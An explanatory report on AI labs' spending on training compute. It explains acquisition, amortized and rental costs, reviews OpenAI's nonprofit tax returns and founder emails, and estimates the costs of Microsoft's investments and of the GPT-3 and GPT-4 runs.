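# Spending on AI training compute by lab, 2018 to 2025

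## What counts as spending on training compute

Training compute is the arithmetic used to make an AI model, not to run the finished model for users. A lab, meaning an organisation or a division of a company that trains large models, pays for this arithmetic by buying or renting specialised hardware. In the late 2010s, a leading lab could manage with a few million dollars' worth a year, but by 2025 one lab was spending more than ten billion dollars a year. Published figures for a single model can differ by a factor of ten or more and all be correct, because "cost" may mean the full price of the hardware, the portion of that price used up in training the model, or what someone else would have paid to rent the hardware.

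### A training run and the machines behind it

A language model is a collection of adjustable numbers called parameters. During a training run, software feeds the model batches of text, compares its predictions of the next word fragment (a "token") with the real text, and adjusts every parameter slightly to improve its predictions. This process repeats for weeks or months. Engineers measure the total work in arithmetic operations (FLOP). A common rule of thumb is that training takes six FLOP per parameter per token. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), a technical report from Meta, gives 405 billion parameters and a budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the largest Llama 3 model, which implies about 15.6 trillion tokens by that rule.

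Training a large model takes many accelerators, which are chips built for the parallel arithmetic of AI training, such as Nvidia GPUs and Google TPUs. In *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021) calculated that GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model of 2020, would have taken about 288 years to train on a single Nvidia V100. A single chip also has too little memory. At two bytes per parameter, Meta's 405-billion-parameter model takes up 810 gigabytes, and each of the H100 GPUs that Meta used holds 80.

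Engineers split each layer of the model among the GPUs in one server, place different layers on different servers, and run many copies of this arrangement in parallel, each on different text. After every step, the copies must combine their corrections to the model before any of them can continue. The GPUs therefore have to sit in a cluster with a network fast enough for them to train one model together, and one broken part can stop thousands of working ones. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey, reports that Meta counted 466 interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs.

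The cluster Meta used had about 24,000 GPUs. Each server held eight GPUs and two ordinary processors, and three layers of switches connected the servers. Another 7,500 machines provided storage, partly for the saved copies of the model from which a run restarts after a failure. All of this equipment needs electricity and cooling. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development, estimates that an AI data centre at peak load draws 2.44 times the power of its GPUs alone. An ordinary server hall cannot house the equipment without modification. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes an Nvidia rack of 72 GPUs that uses over 100 kilowatts, about ten times the usual figure, and needs liquid cooling. The building, land, substations and fibre links add further costs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimates a typical capital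 cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else.

### One cluster, three prices

A hypothetical lab has a cluster of 10,000 accelerators that cost $450 million installed, or $45,000 per accelerator, including servers, network, building and power supply. The lab expects the cluster to last four years and trains one model on it for 90 days.

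| Measure | What it counts | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition cost | Purchase price of the whole cluster used for the run | $450 million |
| Amortized cost | Share of that price used up during the run, plus energy | $28 million + $2 million = $30 million |
| Rental cost | Accelerator-hours times a cloud provider's hourly price | 21.6 million hours × $2 = $43 million |

The $45,000 figure is hypothetical but realistic. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) puts the hardware cost of Colossus, xAI's cluster of 200,000 chips, at $7 billion, or $35,000 per chip, excluding the building. Like this figure, published acquisition costs often include servers and networking but exclude the data centre and loan interest, so anyone comparing two of them must first check what each covers.

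Amortized cost depends on a guess about how long hardware stays useful. If $450 million of hardware lasts four years, a hypothetical 90-day run uses 6.2% of that life, which comes to $28 million. The charge would be $37 million with a three-year life and $16 million with a seven-year one. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) depreciates hardware at the rate newer chips improve instead of assuming a fixed lifetime, which leaves it worth about 72% of its price after one year. Under that formula, the same run costs about $36 million on a new cluster and $26 million on a year-old one, so the simple four-year rule gives a reasonable estimate.

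Energy adds little to the cost. A 700-watt GPU with its share of server and network equipment draws about 1.2 kilowatts at full load. In Epoch AI's cost model of a typical American AI data centre, equipment runs at 71% of capacity on average, cooling and losses add 14% to energy use, and electricity costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. At those rates, the 10,000 GPUs in the example use 21 million kilowatt-hours over 90 days. That costs $1.8 million, which the example rounds up.

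The rental figure already includes energy, the building, the provider's profit and the risk that its machines will sit idle. Two dollars an hour is a fair middle value for an H100, but the price moves. *The Great GPU Shortage*, a market report from the chip and data-centre research firm SemiAnalysis, says one-year contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. The invented run would cost $37 million at the lower price and $51 million at the higher one. Large customers also negotiate privately, so posted prices are a weak guide to what a lab pays.

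The X in "the model cost X" can therefore correctly be $30 million, $43 million or $450 million. The $30 million figure is useful for judging whether the model earned back what it used up, and the $43 million figure is useful to a competitor with no hardware of its own. But someone has to spend $450 million before 10,000 networked accelerators can be rented out, and a lab that buys them bears the whole sum if its plans fail. The gap is just as wide for real models. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware behind OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $800 million to acquire, against $40 million amortized. Leaving energy aside, buying the cluster in this example costs less than renting it only if the lab keeps it busy for more than about two years and seven months.

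Outsiders often have to estimate cost from FLOP. They divide the FLOP by the number of operations a chip actually performs in an hour, then multiply the resulting chip-hours by a rental price. A chip never reaches its advertised peak, because it spends time waiting for data and for other chips. Meta reported utilisation of 38% to 43% of peak. If the 10,000 accelerators are H100s running at 40%, they perform about 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the 90 days, somewhat less than Meta's largest Llama 3 run. An analyst who knew that FLOP figure but assumed 20% utilisation would estimate the rental cost at $86 million, twice the actual cost.

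### Beyond the final run

All three prices so far cover only the final training run, which produces the released model. Before that run, a lab also uses compute for small-scale experiments, failed attempts, generating artificial training data and training models it never releases. This report uses "research compute" to mean all the compute a lab uses to develop models, including the final run.

The final training run usually accounts for less than half of a lab's research compute spending. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that final runs made up between roughly a tenth and a quarter of this spending at three companies, including OpenAI. If the $43 million run were the invented lab's only release of the year, those shares would imply $190 million to $450 million of research compute. The upper figure matches the price of the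 cluster by coincidence. Renting the 10,000 accelerators for a full year would cost $175 million, which is below the low end of that range, so the lab would need more machines than the final run used.

Cottier and colleagues had assumed a lower total, 1.2 to 4 times the final run. Their evidence came largely from models of 2020 to 2022, and they counted only the work that led to one particular model. Denain and Wu counted a company's whole research budget, including unsuccessful work, so both estimates can be right. Denain and Wu also point out that they compare spending rather than FLOP, and that chips are idle more often during experiments than during final runs, so the final run's share of FLOP is probably higher than its share of spending.

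Inference compute, which runs finished models for users, does not count as training spending, though the same chips can do either job. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) finds that OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split roughly equally between research and inference. A lab's total compute bill is therefore larger than its spending on research compute, which itself covers more than final training runs.

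Capital expenditure is money that a company spends on long-lived assets such as chips and data centres. If the invented lab buys its cluster, it records $450 million of capital expenditure in the year of purchase and then $112.5 million of depreciation in each of four years. If it rents, the cloud provider records the $450 million and the lab records only rent. Adding the provider's capital expenditure to the lab's rent would count the same machines twice. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, so their spending appears mostly as payments to cloud companies. Those companies' capital expenditure is not a good measure of the labs' spending, because Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to the leading labs.

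Compute commitments are contracts to pay for computing in the future, so they produce the largest figures but are the least useful for measuring spending in any one year. If the invented lab had signed a four-year lease on its cluster at $2 an hour, the reported deal would have been worth $700 million, with $43 million of it falling in the first 90 days. Real contracts run longer. Anthropic's share prospectus showed commitments of between $542 billion and $567 billion for future computing and infrastructure, according to Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026). The company's compute expense in the second quarter of 2026 was $5.6 billion, about a hundredth of that. An amended filing in November raised purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, to $900.9 billion. Of this, $70.7 billion was due in the twelve months after September 2026, according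 to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

### How far to trust a figure

Public figures for labs' spending come from four kinds of sources, listed here in rough order from most to least trustworthy: audited accounts and official filings, company statements, press reports of internal documents, and outside estimates based on chip counts.

Auditors check the totals in a company's accounts, and a company that misleads investors in an official filing risks legal trouble, but accounts rarely list training separately. Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* made public OpenAI's audited figures for 2024, which include $7.81 billion of research and development in total costs of $12.48 billion. A research and development line normally includes salaries as well as computing. Depreciation also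 depends on the lifetime that management picks for its chips, and in the example that choice alone changed the cost of one run from $16 million to $37 million.

Companies tend to disclose more about their hardware than about what they spent on it. Meta's report on Llama 3 gives the number of GPUs and the FLOP, but the price per GPU has to come from another source. OpenAI has disclosed the power capacity of its computing, about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the later figure is equivalent to between 1.25 and 2.19 million H100s. A company can also choose a figure that suits its image, quoting the amortized or rental cost of its final run to look thrifty or its commitments to look formidable.

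Press reports of internal documents are often the only source on a private company's budget, but reporters depend on the categories those documents use. Palazzolo, Efrati and Weinberg, in *OpenAI's First Half Results*, attributed much of the company's $2.5 billion cash burn in early 2025 to developing AI and running ChatGPT, which combines research and inference. Press accounts of OpenAI's 2024 compute budget relied on investor documents from September of that year, so the figures for the last quarter were projections, as Epoch AI warns. The documents also listed "compute to train models" separately from "research compute amortization", and Epoch AI's analysts could not determine exactly how the two differed.

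Estimates from chip counts have the largest errors, but they cover the most labs because they don't require any financial disclosure. Cottier and colleagues judge their acquisition costs accurate to within a factor of two for GPUs. Google's TPUs have no sale price, and their true cost could be anywhere from a fifth of the estimate to four times it. Amortized costs are less certain, and if an outsider estimated the invented run at $30 million, the true figure could be anywhere from $9 million to $120 million. Meta's OPT-175B, from 2022, is one of the few models with a published cost. Meta reported $1.98 million, while Cottier and colleagues estimated $1.5 million from rental prices and $0.7 million from amortization.

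Lower-ranked sources are more useful for some questions. When a company's audited accounts do not break out the cost of a single model, a chip count can at least bound it. Denain and Wu combined the two kinds of source to estimate the final training runs' share of research compute spending at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. They divided their own estimates of the cost of the final runs by the research compute spending in the companies' stock-exchange filings. Z.ai's reported figure covers only computing services it bought from others and omits the hardware it owns, so its true research compute spending was probably larger, and the final runs' share of it smaller, than the calculation suggests.

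## OpenAI as a nonprofit, 2016 to 2018

OpenAI's founders announced it in December 2015 as a charity. American charities must file a public tax return, Form 990, every year, so OpenAI's early budget is easier to reconstruct than those of most later labs. *Openai Inc*, a page in ProPublica's database of charity returns, lists total expenses of $11.2 million for 2016, $28.7 million for 2017 and $51.5 million for 2018. OpenAI earned nothing from selling services in those years and had no paying users to serve, so its cloud bill is a close guide to its research compute.

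| | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total expenses | $11.2 million | $28.7 million | $51.5 million |
| Pay and benefits | $7.1 million | $15.8 million | $15.4 million |
| Cloud computing | $2.3 million | $7.9 million | $30.6 million |
| Cloud share of total | 21% | 28% | 59% |
| Buildings and equipment owned at year end, after depreciation | $0.6 million | $1.4 million | $1.6 million |

The 2018 cloud figure is easy to miss because it falls outside the form's standard expense lines, which add up to $20.7 million. The other $30.8 million is itemized in the return's underlying data fields, which Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc* reproduces. OpenAI entered $30,574,302 as "Cloud Computing Expenses", and the remaining $235,000 went on recruiting and professional development. Siviq also shows that the 2016 return lists $2.3 million as "Cloud Computing Expenses".

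OpenAI's cloud spending more than tripled in 2017 and almost quadrupled in 2018. The 2018 increase accounted for nearly all of the $22.9 million rise in total expenses from 2017, while pay fell slightly. In 2016 OpenAI paid its research director, Ilya Sutskever, $1.9 million, not far short of its total cloud spending that year. The 2016 return lists 52 employees, so OpenAI spent an average of $136,000 per employee on pay and benefits and $45,000 on cloud computing. By 2018 it had 113 employees, and cloud spending per employee had risen to $271,000 while pay and benefits were still $136,000.

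### Computing missing from the returns

Form 990 records what a charity pays, and OpenAI got some of its computing cheaply or for free. In September 2016 Sam Altman sent Elon Musk, his fellow co-founder and a major donor, draft terms from Microsoft. OpenAI would pay $10 million for cloud computing with a list price of $60 million over three years. Musk disliked a clause requiring OpenAI to promote Microsoft's products. Within days an aide reported that Microsoft would drop the clause and do the deal "for a full $50m", but didn't specify how much of that OpenAI would pay. The exchange appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of emails made public through a later lawsuit.

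Under the first draft, OpenAI would have recorded $3.3 million a year for computing with a list price of $20 million a year, assuming both were spread evenly. The difference overstates the saving, because large customers rarely pay list price. But OpenAI's entire cloud bill in 2016 was $2.3 million, so even a much smaller discount would have mattered.

Nvidia also gave OpenAI a DGX-1, a small supercomputer for AI research, in August 2016. AInauten's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* lists the gift among the highlights of the trial exhibits. The gift does not appear in the 2016 return, where the only non-cash donation is a $3.8 million item valued as a loan balance. The 2018 return lists donated shares, intellectual property and $14,105 of miscellaneous gifts, but no computing. OpenAI's audited expenses for 2018 match the return exactly, so the auditors did not add a value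 for donated computing either. The cloud figures are best read as minimums, and they are probably further below the true value in 2016 and 2017 than in 2018.

### How a video game changed the founders' view

In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that AI was short of key ideas, that these came from top people, and that massive clusters played "a less important role". In June 2017 he asked for ten times as many GPUs within two months. Much of what happened in between concerned Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five fight over a map.

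OpenAI trained its Dota program by having it play against itself. CPU cores simulated the games and GPUs used the results to train the neural network, so more machines meant more games per day. In a June 2017 update, Sutskever wrote that every Dota experiment already used more than 1,000 cores. Those experiments used a simplified one-on-one version of the game and a very small network, and adding machines was still improving the results. Sutskever expected each experiment on the full five-on-five game to be at least ten times larger.

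In the same update, Sutskever wrote that a lab could use a large cluster to run many experiments side by side or one big experiment quickly. Until recently only the first had been practical, so a university could run a single experiment as large as any of Google's. Researchers had since learned to combine hundreds of GPUs and hundreds of CPUs in one experiment, 100 times larger than a single machine could run in a similar time. Sutskever judged, without measurements, that 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly, and concluded that the smallest competitive cluster was now 10 to 100 times larger than before. Musk agreed the next day and asked for the cheapest way to stop compute from being a constraint.

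Sutskever also cited evidence from Google and Facebook. Google had used about 100 times the normal amount of compute to design an image classifier automatically, and Facebook had trained an image model almost 256 times as fast on 256 GPUs as on one. But the Dota result was OpenAI's own, and it impressed Musk, who was paying many of the bills. On 11 August 2017 the program beat the world's best players one against one, and that night he called it "the triggering event" for OpenAI's next step. *AI and Compute*, an analysis by OpenAI staff, set out the wider argument publicly in 2018. OpenAI's 2018 tax return lists a dexterous robot hand and a win over a strong Dota team among the year's achievements, but it does not divide the cloud bill between projects.

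### The request for 5,000 GPUs

Sutskever quantified the new view in an email to Musk and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, on 12 July 2017. OpenAI published the email in December 2024, in a post answering Musk's lawsuit, with a passage after the weekly progress notes blacked out (OpenAI, 2024). The *OpenAI Email Archives* have the same text, with the same passage missing.

The email proposed going from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible. Sutskever gave an upper bound of $12 million in capital expenditure and $5–6 million in running costs over the following year. The capital expenditure alone was more than OpenAI's total spending in 2016. The $12 million comes to about $2,700 for each of the 4,400 additional GPUs, compared with the $35,000 per chip that Pilz and colleagues estimate for xAI's Colossus. Sutskever did not name a GPU model, but at that price the plan was probably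 to buy consumer graphics cards, which then cost several hundred dollars each, and the servers to hold them.

Sutskever argued for buying more machines rather than running the existing ones for longer. He wrote that breakthroughs in AI had consistently come from models that took seven to ten days to train, because researchers lose track of their ideas if they wait longer for a result. If the length of a run is fixed, the size of the largest useful experiment depends on the number of chips, so 5,000 GPUs would allow one about eight times larger than 600 would. Labs later trained models for longer than this. Meta, for example, counted interruptions over 54 days of a single run on 16,384 GPUs.

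Sutskever also estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's two AI labs, had around 100,000 GPUs and that Facebook's AI lab had 15,000 to 20,000. DeepMind, Google's other lab, had reportedly rented 5,000 from Brain for AlphaGo, its Go-playing program. By these figures, which were an outsider's guesses, OpenAI was asking for about as many GPUs as DeepMind had used on one project.

OpenAI does not seem to have bought the cluster. The equipment it owned at the end of 2018 had cost $1.9 million in total, less than a sixth of the sum Sutskever proposed. It rented instead, and its cloud bill for 2018 was $30.6 million, compared with $17–18 million for the whole July plan. Either OpenAI used far more computing than Sutskever had asked for a year earlier, or renting cost it much more per GPU than owning would have. The returns list only dollar amounts, so they don't show which explanation is right.

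In the email's best-known line, Sutskever wrote that OpenAI would have to increase its hardware spending exponentially each year, but that there was reason to believe artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, "can ultimately be built with less than $10B in hardware". The email includes no calculation for that figure, but Sutskever assumed that hardware for this kind of AI would get ten times faster every year for four to five years, a gain of 10,000 to 100,000 times, which would have kept the figure low. Progress was much slower. The depreciation rate that Cottier and colleagues use, which follows the improvement in newer chips, implies that a dollar buys roughly four to five times as much computing after four or five years. That rate measures value for money rather than speed, but this difference is too small to explain the gap. Sutskever also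 meant the $10 billion as a total for the whole project, and by 2025 one lab was spending more than that in a year.

### The dispute over who would pay

Altman and Brockman originally planned to raise $100 million. In November 2015 Musk told them that this would sound hopeless beside the spending of Google and Facebook, urged them to announce $1 billion, and promised to cover whatever other donors did not. Donations from 2016 to 2018 came to $96.9 million, closer to the original plan than to $1 billion, and expenses came to $91.5 million. In March 2024 OpenAI said it had received under $45 million from Musk and over $90 million from other donors over its lifetime (OpenAI, 2024). Musk put his own donations at $38 million, in testimony quoted in *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk* (Legum, 2026). Another donor was the foundation behind Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support*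 (2017), which sets out a grant of $10 million a year for three years. One year of that grant would have covered about four months of OpenAI's 2018 cloud bill.

The July email had requested $12 million of hardware. Less than seven weeks later, on 28 August 2017, Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and OpenAI, reported that Brockman and Sutskever wanted to raise much more than $100 million at the outset, because the data centre they needed would cost that much by itself. Zilis thought a first round of $200 million to $1 billion would satisfy them.

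Neither side then thought the charity could stay as it was. Brockman had proposed turning to a for-profit company for research and hardware from 2018, and the founders were considering a merger with Cerebras, a start-up designing AI chips. The talks broke down over control. Musk wanted a majority of the shares, to be chief executive and to appoint four directors. He later told a jury that the majority stake was meant to shrink quickly, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. Sutskever and Brockman wrote on 20 September that the structure could give one person absolute control over AGI. Musk ended the discussions within minutes and refused to fund OpenAI further until they committed to staying. OpenAI says the investor Reid Hoffman then covered salaries and operations.

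These emails became public through the lawsuit Musk filed against OpenAI in 2024. OpenAI published selected emails in two posts, and Musk's side put others into court filings. *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) reports the outcome. OpenAI's March 2024 statement says that the founders realised in early 2017 that they would need "billions of dollars per year", but the 2017 emails mention smaller sums: $12 million of GPUs, a $100 million data centre, a first round of up to $1 billion, and $10 billion of hardware in total over an unstated number of years. The emails do show a sharp rise in what the founders thought they needed, but the figure of billions per year may partly reflect hindsight.

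OpenAI also says in its posts that it rejected Musk's terms because of its mission. Brockman's private notes from September 2017, which the judge quoted in sending the case to trial, suggest a personal financial motive as well. Fortune (2026) reports that Brockman asked "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" and wrote that accepting Musk's terms would destroy both the founders' ability to choose and "the economics". The two motives are compatible, and neither affects whether OpenAI needed the hardware. Sutskever had argued to Musk in June and July, before the arguments about shares began, that the hardware was needed.

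It was less clear at the time than OpenAI later suggested whether donations could have paid for the compute OpenAI needed. When the founders went back to the nonprofit plan in late September, Zilis recorded that Brockman and Sutskever thought a determined effort could raise hundreds of millions of dollars, while Altman saw a definite path only to tens of millions. The 2018 cloud bill supports Altman's caution. If it had kept growing at that year's rate, it would have reached about $118 million in 2019 and $460 million in 2020, and donors would have had to give new money on that scale every year.

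OpenAI looked for other funding, and by January 2018 it was considering a sale of digital coins, which Zilis later described as a way to let buyers purchase compute in advance. Members of the safety team objected, and Musk refused to support it, saying OpenAI would lose its credibility. Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI for Tesla, then told Musk that DeepMind's operating expenses had been around $250 million in 2016, excluding compute, and that OpenAI could not reach the scale to compete with Google. He suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla and funding it from car sales, and Musk agreed. According to OpenAI, the offer to join Tesla included an immediate budget of $1 billion, but OpenAI's staff did not want to work for Tesla. Musk left OpenAI's board in February. By March Altman was designing an investment for four or five large companies, with returns capped at 50 times their investment.

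On 17 December 2018 Altman told Musk that OpenAI had enough money for about two years, even with aggressive growth, and was negotiating to move its computing from Google to Microsoft. The charity ended the year with $18.9 million in cash, less than five months of spending at the 2018 rate, so Altman was presumably counting on money that had not yet arrived. Musk replied "Sounds good" within minutes. On 26 December Musk emailed Sutskever and Brockman that OpenAI had no chance of mattering beside Google without a dramatic change in execution and resources. Several hundred million dollars would not be enough, Musk wrote: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." One billion dollars was 19 times OpenAI's total expenses in 2018.

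Altman and Brockman had reached a similar view of the direction, if not the amount. In March 2019 they announced a company controlled by the charity, with capped returns, and Microsoft invested in it a few months later. Brockman told Fortune (2019) that AGI was "actually a really expensive endeavor" because of the computing it required. The charity's expenses fell to $3.3 million that year as the research moved into the new company, which did not have to file a public tax return.

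## OpenAI and Microsoft, 2019 to 2023

Microsoft bought the machines OpenAI used to train GPT-3 and GPT-4, kept them in its own data centres and rented them to OpenAI. OpenAI paid much of the rent from Microsoft's investment, partly in credits for Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. OpenAI had $18.9 million in cash at the end of 2018, but by 2022 this arrangement had given it the use of a cluster that Cottier and colleagues estimate cost $800 million.

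### Why Microsoft agreed to pay

Microsoft had turned OpenAI down before. In June 2017 Musk asked Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, for 10,000 servers with the latest Nvidia GPUs to train the Dota program. Jason Zander, a Microsoft cloud executive, told Nadella that the cost made the deal a non-starter, and OpenAI took the project to Google. GeekWire found the exchange among the exhibits in Musk's lawsuit, with the sums redacted. In January 2018 OpenAI wanted another $35–50 million of Azure credits. In an email quoted by PC Gamer, Nadella complained that Microsoft was "just renting/discounting" hardware and learning nothing from it. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, couldn't see what Microsoft would gain.

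In June 2019, Scott told Nadella and Bill Gates in an email that he had been wrong to dismiss the labs' game-playing programs, since the labs had reused the same infrastructure for language models. He judged Microsoft to be "multiple years behind the competition in terms of ML scale". Google had published the design of BERT-large, a language model with 340 million parameters, but Microsoft's engineers still needed about six months to train their own copy because their infrastructure was inadequate. The email, *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019), became public in the antitrust case against Google.

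That month Scott and Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, asked Microsoft's board to approve a $1 billion investment. Their memo was an exhibit at the 2026 trial, which GeekWire covered. Scott argued that Azure needed a "frontier AI workload", meaning a customer demanding enough to show Microsoft what it had to build. Google already had such customers in its own labs. Hood wrote in July that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would bring in far more from Azure than from the capped return on its shares. Gates wanted Microsoft to do the work itself.

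Musk's lawyers chose most of these exhibits to support his case, so the record is partial. But Scott's email became public through a different lawsuit, and it gives the same motive as the board memo. Both were written before anyone knew how the investment would turn out, so they are better evidence than executives' testimony seven years later.

### The first billion

Microsoft announced the investment, which went to OpenAI's new capped-profit company, in July 2019. Fortune (2019) reported that OpenAI would train and run its models on Azure and that the two companies would develop supercomputing technology together. According to the court exhibits, Microsoft also had an option to invest a second billion, exclusive cloud rights and a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology. Brockman told Fortune that Microsoft owned a significant but not a majority stake. But Microsoft had contributed 85%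 of the partners' capital, and because votes on major decisions were weighted by capital, it could veto a merger or a change of structure.

Accounts differ on how much of the $1 billion was cash. AI Business (2020) described it as cash. In *Free Rent*, published in The Information, McLaughlin and Holmes cited internal data showing that OpenAI had brought Azure hardly any revenue. They explained that the deal included so many credits that OpenAI could train its models "practically for free". The internal data are stronger evidence than a passing remark in a trade article, though they don't give the split between cash and credits. The difference mattered less than it seems because the contract was exclusive, so any cash OpenAI spent on cloud computing also went back to Microsoft.

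Such terms became common. Staff at the FTC, the US competition regulator, later studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and two partnerships between cloud companies and Anthropic. They found that the deals included commitments by the AI developers to spend a large portion of the investment on the investor's cloud, and discounted computing for the developers.

A cloud credit costs the investor less than its face value. Based on the prices and mark-ups in Cottier and colleagues' study, an Nvidia V100 cost about $23,800, including its share of server and network equipment. Spread over four years, that is 68 cents an hour before power and buildings, while customers of the large cloud providers paid $1.50 or more. If Microsoft had spare machines, a dollar of credit might have cost it 50 or 60 cents. Microsoft also kept the hardware, which it could rent to someone else if OpenAI failed.

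Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, testified that the company had to build Azure infrastructure before it could provide services to OpenAI, according to the Miami Herald. In March 2021 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $2 billion more in OpenAI, but the agreement did not become public until January 2023.

### The 2020 supercomputer

The first joint supercomputer was ready within six months of the 2019 deal. Microsoft said in May 2020 that it had 10,000 GPUs, more than 285,000 CPU cores, and a 400-gigabit-per-second network link for each GPU server. Microsoft built the system exclusively for OpenAI to train its models, and hosted it in Azure. Microsoft compared the system with those on the TOP500 list and ranked it among the five most powerful supercomputers whose details were public.

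During training, the copies of a model exchange corrections over the network after every step. For a model the size of GPT-3, one full set of corrections is 350 gigabytes, which a single server would need seven seconds to send over a 400-gigabit-per-second link. Splitting the model among many servers shortens the wait because each server sends only its part.

The CPU count suggests OpenAI wanted the machine for more than language models. A standard eight-GPU server of the time had about 40 CPU cores, so 10,000 GPUs would have come with around 50,000. Most of the 285,000 cores must have been in separate servers, perhaps for simulations like the Dota games.

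Microsoft did not publish a price for the 10,000-GPU cluster or name the GPU. The GPT-3 paper says that OpenAI used V100s in part of a Microsoft cluster, and at the retail price of $23,800 each, 10,000 V100s would cost about $240 million. Microsoft probably paid less than retail, but this figure excludes the building and the extra CPUs. Buying the cluster would have used about a quarter of Microsoft's 2019 investment in OpenAI. Renting all of it for a year at $1.50 per GPU-hour would have cost $131 million, about four times OpenAI's cloud bill for 2018.

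### What GPT-3 cost

OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. At six FLOP per parameter per token, that took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. A V100 has a peak speed of 125 trillion FLOP per second but reaches perhaps a fifth or a quarter of that on a large model. Around 2020, the big cloud providers charged about $3 an hour for a V100 on demand, and half that or less with a three-year commitment.

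| Actual speed per V100 | Share of peak | GPU-hours | Cost at $1.50 an hour | Cost at $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 trillion per second | 26% | 2.6 million | $3.9 million | $7.8 million |
| 28 trillion per second | 22% | 3.1 million | $4.6 million | $9.2 million |
| 22 trillion per second | 18% | 3.9 million | $5.9 million | $11.7 million |

The cloud company Lambda published the best-known low estimate of GPT-3's training cost, $4.6 million, in 2020. It assumed 28 trillion operations per second per chip and the cheapest three-year price it could find. An online post, *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* (2021), gave a range of $5 million to $12 million without showing the calculation. Reaching $12 million requires the on-demand price and a slower chip. The post assumed 33 trillion operations per second for other models trained on V100s, which would put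 GPT-3 between $4 million at the three-year price and $8 million at the on-demand price.

The published cost estimates differ mostly in the price they assume for compute, since the number of training operations is undisputed. The lower end of the range is more realistic for OpenAI, which had a long-term contract and a discount. Epoch AI's estimate of the amortized cost is even lower, at $2 million. By the same measure, OpenAI's 2019 Dota system cost $4 million, although training it took only about a fifth as many operations.

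All these figures are small compared with the cost of the cluster, whose 10,000 GPUs could have completed the final run in 11 to 16 days. Cottier and colleagues estimate that amortized hardware for GPT-3's entire development, including experiments, cost $4 million, which is under 2% of what 10,000 V100s would have cost to buy.

### What GPT-4 cost

OpenAI left GPT-4's size, hardware and training compute out of its technical report, so every input to a cost calculation is an estimate. Epoch AI puts the training compute at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 68 times GPT-3's. Analysts generally assume that OpenAI used Nvidia's A100, which has a peak of 312 trillion operations per second. At 35% utilisation, the run would have taken 53 million GPU-hours.

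The best available rental prices are from 2024, two years after GPT-4's final run. A news digest, *AI Leadership Makes for a Difficult Balance Sheet*, reports that Microsoft charged OpenAI about $10.30 an hour for an eight-GPU server, or $1.29 per GPU. The public price was $1.71 per GPU on a three-year plan and $3.40 on demand. The run would have cost about $69 million at OpenAI's price, $91 million on the three-year plan and $182 million on demand.

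The acquisition and amortized estimates are consistent with the same assumptions. An A100 with its share of server and network equipment cost about $30,600, so $800 million would buy about 26,000 of them, enough to finish the run in 85 days. By the time training began in spring 2022, each had depreciated to roughly $17,400. The run would use up $34 million of their combined value and about $3 million of electricity. The total of about $37 million is close to Cottier and colleagues' amortized figure of $40 million.

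| | GPT-3 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Amortized cost of the final run | $2 million | $40 million |
| Rental cost of the final run | $4–12 million | $69–182 million |
| Amortized hardware cost of the whole development | $4 million | $90 million |
| Acquisition cost | about $240 million for the full 2020 cluster | $800 million |

Altman gave the only public figure from inside the company. At an MIT event in April 2023, he was asked whether training GPT-4 had cost $100 million and said it had cost more, Wired reported. This does not necessarily contradict the $40 million estimate, because Altman did not say which costs he was counting. The final run alone would cost more than $100 million at on-demand prices. Full development, including staff, would also exceed $100 million at amortized cost. Cottier and colleagues find that hardware made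 up 47% to 64% of the total development cost of the four models they studied. If that share was $90 million for GPT-4, the total was between $140 million and $190 million. Altman seems more likely to have meant the full development cost, since OpenAI did not pay on-demand prices.

### The 2023 investment

In January 2023 Microsoft agreed to invest another $10 billion in OpenAI, bringing its total to $13 billion. The talks had begun the previous summer, before ChatGPT was released. In April 2022 Nadella had written that he did not want Microsoft to end up like IBM, whose personal computers made Microsoft's fortune by running its software. According to GeekWire, he testified in 2026 that Microsoft could not build two supercomputers, one for OpenAI and one for itself, and so had to hold back scarce computing from its own AI teams. Computing credits for OpenAI were therefore no longer cheap for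 Microsoft to provide, because its own teams could have used the same machines.

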